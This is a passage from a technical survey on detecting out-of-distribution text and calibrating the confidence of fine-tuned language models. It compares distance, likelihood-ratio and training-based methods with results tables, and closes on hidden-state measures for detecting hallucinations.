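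Perplexity also failed on many edited texts, even though it easily detected a new dataset. It separated HANS from MNLI with an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 55.0% for confidence. When the edit was a spelling error in one word of an MNLI premise, perplexity scored 43.9% and confidence 57.7%. Misspellings should make text less predictable, so a perplexity score below 50% suggests that the two sets of texts also differed in some other way.

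Perplexity did worst on repeated text. Its AUROC was only 19.6% on the length set, which pads MNLI premises with a repeated phrase. Language models give repeated phrases a high probability, so the padded pairs looked more familiar than ordinary ones.

### Comparing the likelihood before and after fine-tuning

A likelihood ratio may avoid this problem, and it needs no distances. It compares the probability of a text under a language model before and after fine-tuning on in-distribution text. For a text of *T* tokens, the score is

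$$r(x)=\frac{1}{T}\Bigl[\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\log p_{\text{pre-trained}}(x)\Bigr]$$

A low ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the pre-trained model's suggests that the text is OOD. Suppose an ordinary NLI pair has an average log-probability per token of −3.0 under the fine-tuned model and −3.5 under the pre-trained one, while a pair padded with repeated text has −2.0 under both. Perplexity alone ranks the padded pair as more familiar. The log ratio is 0.5 for the ordinary pair and 0 for the padded pair, because the repetition raises both probabilities and its effect cancels out.

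The ratio also has theoretical support. If the two models described in-distribution and OOD text exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test could catch more OOD texts at the same rate of false alarms than a threshold on the full, unaveraged likelihood ratio. In practice, the pre-trained model is only a stand-in for the OOD text that will arrive, and the ratio may be unreliable for text that both models describe badly. The method also requires a generative language model, so a BERT classifier would need a separate one.

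### Near-perfect detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues applied kNN and the Mahalanobis distance to RoBERTa vectors before and after ten rounds of fine-tuning. With 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts on 20 topics) as the in-distribution data, the pre-trained vectors gave an AUROC of 100%, after rounding, for six of the seven OOD datasets and about 99% for the seventh, IMDB. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the AUROC for three kinds of in-distribution and OOD dataset pairs.

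| In-distribution → OOD | kNN, before | Mahalanobis, before | kNN, after | Mahalanobis, after | Confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.2 | 94.5 | 83.3 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 78.1 |
| Some news topics → other news topics | 81.6 | 55.0 | 92.4 | 88.7 | 84.4 |

The angles between vectors help explain this. In the pre-trained model, the average vectors of different newsgroup topics were only about 1.5° apart, so the whole dataset formed one narrow cluster, with other datasets outside it. After one round of fine-tuning, the topics were about 90° apart, and texts from other datasets tended to fall between the topic clusters, where distance is a weaker sign that a text is unfamiliar. In the news data, by contrast, known and unknown topics overlapped in the pre-trained model, and fine-tuning separated them.

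Near-perfect detection is possible without a subtle representation of text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a simple classifier that used only word counts and was trained on examples from both datasets scored at least 96.7% on every background shift. The distance scores are more impressive because they need no OOD examples, but many of these benchmarks compare datasets with very different vocabularies.

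Stopping fine-tuning early can preserve some of the advantage. On IMDB, accuracy was 93.8% after one round and 93.9% after ten, while the Mahalanobis AUROC for detecting SST-2 fell from 95.1% to 89.3%. On 20 Newsgroups, however, stopping after one round would have given an accuracy of 79.1% instead of 85.8% and improved detection of RTE by less than 2 points. In both cases, longer training improved detection by confidence, but distance still worked better.

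These results seem to conflict with the GNOME experiments, in which fine-tuning improved the detection of semantic shift, mostly because the two studies define semantic shift differently. Uppaal and colleagues count 20 Newsgroups → RTE as semantic shift because the labels differ, but the two datasets also differ in genre, length and format, so the pre-trained vectors already separate them. In the GNOME experiments, semantic shift meant unknown classes from the same source, as in the news row of the table. In both studies, fine-tuning RoBERTa hurts detection when the source of the text changes and helps when only the classes are new.

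### Larger models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, a family of generative models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector as the sentence vector. For the harder tests, they took customer requests about banking or travel and treated half of the request types as OOD. The table shows the AUROC of the cosine score, in percent.

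| In-distribution → OOD | 7B, before fine-tuning | 65B, before fine-tuning | 7B, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → datasets for other tasks | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups → datasets for other tasks | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Banking requests → unknown banking requests | 89.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Travel requests → unknown travel requests | 88.7 | 97.6 | 97.8 |

Fine-tuning the 7B model again helped when the OOD texts were close to the training data, but unlike with RoBERTa, it hardly affected detection of other datasets. One reason may be that the researchers trained LLaMA to write out the class name, using LoRA. When they attached an ordinary classifier head instead, the distance scores got worse, much as they had in RoBERTa. They suggest that training the model to write out the class name keeps OOD texts separate from the class clusters, but they compared the two methods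 only on SST-2.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of the cosine score to isotropy, meaning that LLaMA's vectors point in more varied directions than BERT's or RoBERTa's. On the dataset that contains the banking and travel requests, the average cosine between two sentence vectors was 0.47 for the 7B LLaMA model and 0.9991 for the large version of RoBERTa.

That explanation is doubtful for the easier tests. Without fine-tuning, large RoBERTa's cosine score also reached an AUROC of 99.8% on 20 Newsgroups, the same as LLaMA's. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks texts, so even tiny distances can identify OOD texts if theirs are slightly larger than the rest. With SST-2 as the in-distribution data, RoBERTa's cosine score had an AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 97.1% for its Mahalanobis score, so crowding may have mattered there. But LLaMA also differs from RoBERTa in size and training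 data, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

### Choosing what to measure

In the GNOME experiments, fine-tuning removed much of the information about a text's background from the sentence vector. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa still contains much of this information elsewhere. They calculated the Mahalanobis distance using the average of every token's vector in all 12 layers, instead of the last-layer [CLS] vector alone. For a 20-token text, that last-layer vector is one of the 240 vectors averaged.

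| In-distribution → OOD | Last-layer [CLS] | Average over tokens and layers |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 69.9 | 97.6 |
| SST-2 → customer reviews | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| Five news topics → other topics | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| Known requests → unknown requests | 97.6 | 97.9 |

These AUROCs rose mainly for background shift. In the SST-2 model, using the averages raised probes' accuracy at predicting sentence length from 48.6% to 91.3%, and at detecting a swap of two neighbouring words from 74.9% to 88.4%. The large improvement on IMDB may therefore be largely due to the length of its reviews.

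The word-swap result is also relevant to the shuffled sentences that kept their labels with high confidence. A model fine-tuned for sentiment can still represent word order, even if the vector its head uses contains less of this information. Measuring displacement only in the last-layer [CLS] vector could easily miss a change in word order.

In Uppaal and colleagues' tests with 20 Newsgroups, the first token's vector and the average of the token vectors gave almost identical results before fine-tuning. The two differ more after fine-tuning, perhaps because the head uses only the first token's vector.

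But an average can also hide differences. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no score based on them can separate the two groups.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. If the columns of *Z* are the token vectors and *w* is a direction learned in training, the pooled vector is

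$$\bar z = Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top}w)$$

where β controls how unequal the weights are. With *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar text get weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). Both tokens of an OOD text get a weight of 0.5, which puts the pooled vector at (0, 0). AP-OOD projects the pooled vector onto *w*, does the same with the pooled training tokens, and squares the difference. In this example, the result is 0 for familiar texts and about 3.7 for OOD ones. The full method adds up such differences over many learned directions. If β is 0 and there are as many directions as dimensions, it can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

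Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news. Its AUROC averaged 98.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 88.4% for the Mahalanobis distance between plain averages. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, AP-OOD reached 97.5%, compared with 69.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. The gain was much smaller for English–French translation, where the average AUROC rose from 71.0% to 74.8%. On that task, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD also accepted 75% of the OOD ones. Both models generate text, so the results don't show how much a BERT classifier would benefit.

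### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A detector can be good at identifying unfamiliar text but poor at identifying errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would give every OOD text a score of 1 and every familiar text 0. The last column shows this detector's AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones, calculated for equal numbers of familiar and OOD texts. The accuracies come from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*.

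| In-distribution → OOD | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, OOD | AUROC for OOD texts | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 93.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 49 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 93.8 | 92.0 | 100 | 53 |
| SNLI → RTE | 90.1 | 67.5 | 100 | 67 |

In a mixture of 1,000 SST-2 sentences and 1,000 IMDB reviews, the model would make 62 errors on the sentences and 80 on the reviews. Rejecting every review would avoid those 80 errors but also discard 920 correct answers. The model is slightly more accurate on Yelp than on SST-2, so in a mixture of those two, a perfect OOD detector would be slightly worse than chance at finding errors.

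A model can also mislabel familiar texts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA model on one example per class of 20 Newsgroups. Its cosine score detected texts from other datasets with an AUROC of 99.1%, but the model classified only 46.3% of familiar texts correctly.

The application determines whether a model should reject unfamiliar text that it may well get right. Uppaal and colleagues recommend abstaining on all OOD data in high-risk settings, where an expert can review the flagged cases. They contrast this with selective prediction, where the goal is to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping accuracy high. Like selective prediction, hallucination detection is more about errors than unfamiliarity, since its purpose is to find untruthful answers from generative models.

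### A critique of OOD detection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is mistaken. In their view, confidence measures how uncertain the model is about which known class to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the model's representation is. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and training a classifier only on its own classes does not require it to learn to distinguish inputs from different sources.

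Their examples are images. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs as OOD images. The vectors for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A familiar image can also be ambiguous, so low confidence doesn't show that an image is OOD.

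They also tested four image models trained on the ImageNet collection. Even a linear classifier trained on examples of both the familiar and the OOD vectors could not cleanly separate the hardest OOD dataset. They describe the remaining errors as irreducible for any method based on those vectors. Where the vectors contained useful differences, irrelevant directions still obscured them. Using OOD examples to choose the best directions improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset worsened detection of others.

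The linear test doesn't justify calling the overlap "irreducible". If OOD vectors formed a ring around the familiar ones, no straight boundary could separate the groups, but distance from the centre would do so perfectly. Overlap in one vector also doesn't show that the whole model has lost the information. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC for IMDB from 69.9% to 97.6% without changing the fine-tuned model's weights.

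The best reply for language models is that pre-training teaches their encoders many distinctions that the classifier doesn't need, and some of these help with detection. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove the basic mismatch, and they are right that neither is guaranteed to do so. The pre-trained encoder that detected nearly every change of dataset had a Mahalanobis AUROC of only 55.0% for new news topics. Which vectors work best depends on the kind of shift, which the user may not know in advance. Detection is therefore less reliable than the best benchmark results suggest, but it can still be useful when the user knows what kind of unfamiliar text to expect.

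### What detection scores imply about overconfidence

A high AUROC for a distance score doesn't directly show whether a model is overconfident, because the score doesn't include the model's confidence. The SST-2 model's vectors can be used to detect that an IMDB review is unfamiliar even when high confidence in the review's label is justified.

A model can be severely overconfident even when confidence itself has a high AUROC. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.999 on every familiar text and 0.990 on every meaningless one. The AUROC is 100%, but the model is far too confident about the meaningless texts.

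A low AUROC can be more informative when the inputs have no correct label. If a model's confidence is almost always near 99% on familiar text and doesn't separate familiar from meaningless text, it must also be near 99% on much of the meaningless text. The same AUROC would be harmless on OOD texts that the model classifies correctly. In the RTE → SNLI test, the AUROC of confidence was 45.1%, so confidence tended to be slightly higher on the OOD texts. But accuracy was also higher on those texts, at 82.0% compared with 75.1%, so the higher confidence was justified.

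Correcting overconfidence with a distance score also requires knowing how accuracy changes with distance. A text far from the SST-2 training data might be a Yelp review, which the model usually labels correctly, or a shuffled sentence with no correct label. Lowering the model's confidence by the same amount on both would make it underconfident on the reviews or leave it overconfident on the shuffled sentences.

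## Training models to be less confident on perturbed text

Researchers can train a model to be less confident on unfamiliar text instead of correcting its confidence afterwards. This training also tests the geometric account of confidence. With a linear last layer, it can lower confidence on perturbed text only if the text's vector moves closer to a decision boundary, the boundary moves closer to the vector, or the normals get shorter. However, most researchers who have tried this recorded only the outputs.

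### Distribution collapse

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *NoiER*, use the term "distribution collapse" for a fine-tuned model that gives OOD sentences high confidence and can't tell them from in-distribution ones. To measure it, they first calculate how far a model's outputs on a set of texts *S* are from the uniform distribution *u*, which gives every class the same probability:

$$\mathrm{UD}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(p(s),u\bigr)$$

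Here $p(s)$ is the list of class probabilities for text *s*. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when they are identical. The disparity is UD for in-distribution texts minus UD for OOD texts. A negative disparity means that the model's outputs are, on average, further from uniform on the OOD texts. In natural logarithms, a completely certain prediction has a divergence from uniform of 0.22 with two classes and 0.42 with five, so disparities are hard to compare between tasks.

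Jang and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned BERT and four other pre-trained models on three datasets: AG's News headlines in four topics, headlines of real and fake news, and tweets about COVID-19 in five sentiment classes. The tweets served as OOD text for both headline datasets, and the headlines as OOD text for the tweets. The table gives BERT's F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) on the classification task and its AUROC for separating in-distribution from OOD text by confidence.

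| In-distribution | OOD | F1 | Disparity × 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | Tweets | 89.40 | 7.25 | 75.87 |
| Fake News | Tweets | 98.55 | 0.64 | 58.06 |
| Tweets | Both headline datasets | 83.17 | −2.13 | 40.65 |

Another table in the paper swaps BERT's AUROC on AG's News with DistilBERT's, 76.96%, but a third agrees with the figure given here.

An AUROC of 40.65% means that a random headline usually received higher confidence than a random tweet, even though BERT had trained on tweets. The other four models did about as badly. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 73.20%, but its F1 on the tweets was only 37.10. BERT's low AUROC may be partly because the tweets are hard to classify, which justifies lower confidence on them. A uniform output also may not always be right for the headlines, since a headline about a disaster could reasonably count as negative.

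### Training on noisy copies

Their remedy, noise entropy regularisation, changes each training step as follows:

1. Run a batch of labelled sentences through the model and compute the usual classification loss.
2. Make a noisy copy of each sentence with one randomly chosen edit: delete some words, shuffle some, or replace some with random strings.
3. Compute the average JSD between the model's outputs on the noisy copies and the uniform distribution.
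4. Add this average to the classification loss and update the whole model.

With the tweets as in-distribution data, training with all three edits raised BERT's AUROC from 40.65% to 86.52% and lowered its F1 from 83.17 to 81.70. The best choice of edits raised AUROC to 90.82% and lowered F1 to 80.77. It also raised the disparity from −2.13 to 35.95, so the model's outputs on headlines became much closer to uniform relative to its outputs on tweets.

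The training loss uses no OOD text, but Jang and Lukasiewicz chose the strength of the edits using the disparity on validation data, which can't be calculated without OOD text. The results may therefore somewhat overstate how well the method works for a user who has no OOD text.

The best edit differed between datasets, as these AUROCs for DistilBERT show:

| Edits used in training | AG's News | Fake News | Tweets |
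|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.57 | 83.51 | 92.43 |
| Deletion only | 64.55 | 71.75 | 94.96 |
| Shuffling only | 76.33 | 59.35 | 78.77 |
| Replacement only | 93.57 | 83.81 | 70.60 |

Jang and Lukasiewicz attribute this to sentence length. AG's News headlines average about 10 tokens and the tweets about 42. Deleting a word from a short headline often changes little. For example, "HP shares tumble on profit news" becomes "HP shares tumble profit news", which is still obviously business news. Training a model to be undecided about this sentence teaches it to be underconfident.

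The noise may also work best when it resembles the OOD text. Replacement worked best when the OOD texts were tweets, and it inserts strings such as "7Z" and "0MUFHF", which look more like Twitter usernames than news. Deletion worked best when the OOD texts were headlines, and it makes tweets shorter and more clipped, a little like headlines. Length and the type of OOD text vary together in these three tests, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

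Two control experiments show that training a model to be less confident in general isn't enough. DistilBERT's AUROC was 41.6% with ordinary training, 44.3% when Jang and Lukasiewicz applied the penalty to the original tweets, and 40.1% when they added random noise to the sentence representations instead of editing the text. The result with noise would make sense if real unfamiliar sentences rarely have representations like those produced by adding random noise to training sentences' representations.

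### Samples on and off the data manifold

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, generate their training samples by changing the token vectors that enter BERT instead of the words. They assume that ordinary text lies near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For each training sentence, they create two samples:

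- For the on-manifold sample, they choose another training sentence at random. They then change each number in the first sentence's input vectors by at most 0.0001, in the direction that brings its sentence vector closer to the other's by cosine distance. The target is 90% the first sentence's label and 10% the second's.
- For the off-manifold sample, they make a change of 0.001 in the direction that increases the model's error, and train the model to spread its probability evenly over the classes.

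The formula printed for cosine distance is the one for cosine similarity. This is presumably a misprint, because minimising it would push the two vectors apart.

The off-manifold direction also may not point outward, despite its name. In a two-class model, the small change that increases the error fastest reduces the correct class's lead, so it moves the sentence vector towards the decision boundary. Training on these samples could leave the model just as confident about strange texts deep inside a class region, unless its effect spreads that far.

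The results suggest it does spread to some extent. In the table, detection is the F1 score for flagging texts as OOD when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, averaged over thresholds up to 0.5. Unlike AUROC, this score is low if the model is confident about OOD texts, even when it is more confident about familiar ones. It would be useless for two-class models, whose confidence can't fall below 0.5, but these datasets have at least ten classes. Each cell gives the results for ordinary fine-tuning, temperature scaling, and Kong and colleagues' method, in that order.

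| In-distribution → OOD | ECE (%) | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 11.61 / 8.17 / 4.43 | 21.65 / 32.64 / 63.92 |
| 15 newsgroups → the other five | 9.24 / 4.42 / 3.69 | 2.66 / 6.62 / 9.69 |
| Scientific articles → AG's News | 6.74 / 4.43 / 3.04 | 49.84 / 53.32 / 71.13 |
| Yahoo questions → Yelp | 10.54 / 4.24 / 3.42 | 13.88 / 20.27 / 29.40 |

Accuracy changed by less than half a point. Detection improved everywhere but remained poor for the five unseen newsgroups, where the OOD texts came from the same source as the training data.

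Both kinds of sample contributed to detection. On the full 20 Newsgroups dataset, the detection score was 55.40% with only off-manifold samples and 43.87% with only on-manifold samples. Combining the two wasn't always best for in-distribution calibration. On the 15 newsgroups, using only on-manifold samples with a larger change to the input vectors lowered the ECE to 2.77% and gave higher accuracy than the combination.

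Kong and colleagues also found that the ECE rose sharply when the off-manifold change was too small, because the samples were so close to ordinary text that the model became underconfident on ordinary text. The nearly unchanged headlines pose the same risk, because penalising confidence on text too close to the training data also penalises justified confidence.

### Comparison with real unfamiliar text

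In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan (2021) reran the manifold method and compared it with outlier exposure, which trains the model to give equal probability to every class on real text from another source, here Wikipedia. The table gives BERT's average AUROC over five OOD datasets.

| In-distribution | Ordinary confidence | Manifold method | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
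| 20 Newsgroups | 91.75 | 95.74 | 98.62 |
| TREC (questions) | 63.46 | 76.79 | 95.34 |
| SST (film reviews) | 75.59 | 81.80 | 86.65 |

The manifold method beat ordinary confidence on average for all three datasets, and outlier exposure beat both. However, the manifold method was better than outlier exposure at separating IMDB reviews from SST sentences, at 93.9% compared with 83.5%. This suggests that generated samples are most useful when the OOD text is close to the training data.

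Hu and Khan also report that sentences made entirely of random words didn't help as outliers, though they give no figures. A model can probably recognise such sentences without learning much about real text. Jang and Lukasiewicz replaced only some of the words, which made the altered sentences harder to distinguish from real ones.

Even a perfectly trained uniform output has a disadvantage, because it gives the same confidence to ambiguous and irrelevant text. Hu and Khan give the examples of a restaurant review that mixes praise with criticism and the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry." A sentiment model should be 50% confident about either. To distinguish them, their model estimates an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class and computes

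$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{\sum_j(e_j+1)},\qquad \mathrm{vacuity}=\frac{K}{\sum_j(e_j+1)}$$

where *K* is the number of classes. If the mixed review has 49 units of evidence for each class and the irrelevant sentence has none, both get a probability of 0.5, but their vacuities are 0.02 and 1. Hu and Khan train the model to give outliers high vacuity. With Wikipedia text and off-manifold samples together, this raised the average AUROC on SST to 91.92%.

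### Lower confidence without better generalisation

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether this kind of training also makes question-answering models more accurate on new datasets. They hoped that a model forced to notice missing words and scrambled syntax would read more like people do. Their models select an answer from a passage, and they perturbed the input by deleting the function words, deleting the question, shuffling the words within each sentence, or shuffling the sentences.

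The penalty worked on the edits used in training. Uncertainty was measured by entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain where the answer starts and ends, and 11.9 when it spreads its probability evenly over the passage. RoBERTa's average entropy on passages with shuffled words rose from 2.8 to 11.9. But the effect often didn't transfer to other edits. Training BERT on inputs with the question removed raised its entropy on inputs without function words only from 3.4 to 3.7. This adds to the doubts about Gupta and colleagues' detection rates for meaningless text.

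Training on all four edits left RoBERTa's F1 on its own dataset, SQuAD, unchanged, but didn't improve it on any of the others:

| Test set | Ordinary training | Penalty on all four edits |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| NewsQA | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| Natural Questions | 61.8 | 25.3 |
| SearchQA | 30.7 | 14.4 |

BERT's scores changed little. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the edited texts are too unnatural to teach a model anything useful about real ones. The collapse on Natural Questions may have a more specific cause. RoBERTa scored 17.5 there when sentence shuffling was the only edit, and at least 57.0 with any of the other three edits alone. People can also often still answer questions about passages with shuffled sentences, scoring 53.2 on them, compared with 10.8 when the words are shuffled. Training the model to be completely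 uncertain about such passages could easily make it fail to answer questions about real passages that are merely disjointed.

Lower confidence and better generalisation are different goals because confidence depends on how far a vector is from the boundary, while accuracy depends on which side it is on. Suppose a sentiment model has a score difference of 6 on each of four restaurant reviews and classifies three of them correctly. Its confidence is 99.8% and its accuracy is 75%. If training shrinks every score difference to 1.1, its confidence falls to 75%. The model is now calibrated on these reviews, but it still gets the same review wrong. Correcting the error would require moving that review's vector across the boundary, and a penalty for confidence on meaningless text doesn't indicate which vectors should cross.

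Penalising confidence can still help generalisation if the edit targets an unreliable shortcut. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) addresses classifiers' reliance on a few keywords. It removes about 90% of the words that aren't keywords and trains the model towards a uniform output on the remaining text. It also hides keywords and trains the model to reconstruct them from their context.

When BERT was trained on food reviews, using both parts raised its accuracy on SST-2 from 64.6% to 80.0%, and using the confidence penalty alone raised it to 75.8%. The penalty alone improved accuracy in five of six such transfers between review datasets. However, that comparison uses an unusual classifier that decides separately whether each class applies. An ordinary softmax classifier without any penalty was more accurate than the penalised model in three of the six transfers. The evidence that the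 penalty improves generalisation is therefore mixed, but it shows that the result for question answering isn't universal.

### Evidence from the vectors

Jang and Lukasiewicz, Kong and colleagues, Hu and Khan, and Shinoda and colleagues report their models' outputs but no measurements of the vectors. Moon and colleagues published only t-SNE plots of the vectors, in which familiar and OOD reviews overlapped less after training with their method.

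In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) measure distances to decide how many words of a training sentence to mask. They mask the words one at a time, starting with those that receive the most attention from the [CLS] token, and stop when the sentence's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average exceeds that of every training sentence in its class. They then retrain the model with the masked sentences as an extra class, replacing the masks with random words. The retraining uses a contrastive loss, which pulls vectors of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

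These are the average distances from the SST-2 training data in an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, before the retraining:

| Text | Distance (thousands) |
|---|---|
| SST-2 test sentences | 1.64 |
| IMDB reviews | 1.73 |
| Yelp reviews | 2.22 |
| Masked SST-2 sentences | 3.25 |
| News | 7.01 |

The masked sentences are further away than the test sentences by design. But they are also further away than real reviews from other sources, so these artificial outliers don't always fall where they are meant to, between familiar and OOD text.

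The retraining still helped with Yelp. The next table compares the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and of confidence, before and after it.

| In-distribution → OOD | Distance, before | Distance, after | Confidence, before | Confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 64.6 | 92.8 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 91.0 | 97.6 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| Five news topics → other topics | 79.8 | 81.8 | 74.1 | 74.6 |

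In the first row, training made the model's vectors much better at revealing unfamiliar text, but its confidence improved at this by only 3 points. This is possible because the contrastive loss pushes the masked sentences away from the classes without requiring them to lie near a decision boundary.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the contrastive loss with a penalty that pushes the outputs on masked sentences towards a uniform distribution. With this penalty, the distance score's AUROC for Yelp was 85.7%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. (Their comparison lists 67.1% for ordinary training, which seems to be the AUROC of the confidence score.) So penalizing only the outputs appears to have changed the vectors considerably.

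A penalty that trains the model toward uniform outputs does constrain its internal representation, although Kim and colleagues argue that it can't. With a linear last layer and *K* classes, a uniform output requires *K* − 1 score differences to be zero, which fixes the vector's position in up to *K* − 1 directions. For two-class sentiment, that is one direction out of 768, so the vector can still move anywhere along the boundary. Kim and colleagues don't report the confidence of the model trained with this penalty, or how far the masked sentences' vectors moved relative to its boundary. Their results support the link between training, vectors and outputs, but don't show how much of a fall in confidence comes from moving the vectors and how much from changing the head.

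## Hidden-state geometry and confidence in generative models

A model that writes text also ends in a linear layer and a softmax, so the exact relation between boundary distance and confidence still holds for each token it writes. But its classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and an answer is a sequence of classifications, each of which depends on the ones before. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer, and the final linear layer takes the last layer's hidden state as input.

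Nearly all the models in the experiments below are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them after pre-training to follow many kinds of request. Only one experiment involves further training on a single task, so most of this evidence is about a different kind of model from the fine-tuned classifiers discussed so far.

### Confidence and boundaries for whole answers

Researchers measure the confidence of a written answer in several ways. Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5:

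- The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.49. This falls with length, so 100 tokens at 0.99 each have a joint probability of only 0.37.
- The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.79. Its reciprocal is the answer's perplexity.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when someone shows it the answer and asks whether it is correct.
- Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree.

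The first two depend on wording. If a model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", the probability of either answer understates the model's confidence that the city is Canberra.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a decision boundary for whole answers. It consists of the prompts for which the two most probable answers are equally probable. To measure how close a prompt *x* is to the boundary, they use the decision potential

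$$\Phi(x)=\bigl(\log P(y_1\mid x)-\log P(y_2\mid x)\bigr)^2$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two most probable answers. The potential is zero exactly on the boundary. For a single token, it is the square of the score difference between the top two tokens. For longer answers, the potential doesn't determine the confidence. Two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 have a potential of 0.48, and so do two answers with probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0003.

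The model also does not always write the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with 0.4. After A, the model writes *x* with probability 0.55 or *y* with 0.45, and after B it always writes *z*. The most probable answer is B*z*, at 0.40, but a model that picks the most probable token at each step writes A*x*, at 0.33. Changing the temperature can move the boundary between whole answers if it is applied to each token separately, as it usually is. Liang and colleagues state that the boundary stays where it is, which is true for a single token. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 raises A*x* to 0.41 and lowers B*z* to 0.31, so the same prompt is now in the region of A*x* instead of B*z*.

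Computing the potential exactly would mean comparing every possible answer. For a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the number of possible answers has about 170,000 digits. Liang and colleagues therefore sample *K* answers and compare the two most probable ones in the sample. Their main bound on the resulting error, Theorem 4.7, is false in general. For example, a prompt's best answer might have a probability of 0.5, its second-best 0.001, and its remaining answers one in a million each. A sample of 100 misses the second-best answer about 90% of the time. The estimated potential is then about 172 instead of 39, an error of about 134, but according to the theorem the error should be below 47 with a probability of at least 90%. Theorem 4.8 is sound because it accounts for the chance of sampling a good runner-up. For this prompt, it requires about 3,000 samples for 90% certainty.

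In the experiments, using 10,000 samples kept the error below 64 with 90% confidence. An error of 64 is large near the boundary, because it would make one of two equally probable answers look about 3,000 times more probable than the other.

They also map the potential for harmful requests before and after safety training. The surface is lower and flatter after training, which they interpret as a strong preference for refusal. But by their definition, a low potential means the top two answers are nearly tied. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I can't help with that" could easily be nearly tied even when the model is certain to refuse. A boundary between whole answers therefore mixes uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. The studies that predict errors mostly use single tokens or hidden states instead.

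### Distance to the boundary between tokens

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, test whether hidden states lie closer to token boundaries when an answer is wrong. They adapt Liu and Qin's detector for classifiers, and count any incorrect answer as a hallucination. At each step, they calculate the distance from the hidden state *h* to the boundaries between the top token *i* and its *k* highest-scoring alternatives, and divide by the length of *h*:

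$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\frac{z_i-z_j}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

They then average *s* over all the tokens in the answer. (The general formula divides by the distance from *h* to the average training vector, which they place at the origin for models without biases in the last layer, such as Llama 3.2.)

Without biases, dividing by the length makes each term the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the normal, so the score, like cosine distance, does not depend on the hidden state's length. In the earlier two-class example, doubling (2, 2) to (4, 4) raised the confidence from 0.982 to 0.9997, but this score is 0.707 for both vectors. A second score in the paper, closeness to the output weights, also does not depend on length, because it is the top token's score divided by the length of *h*.

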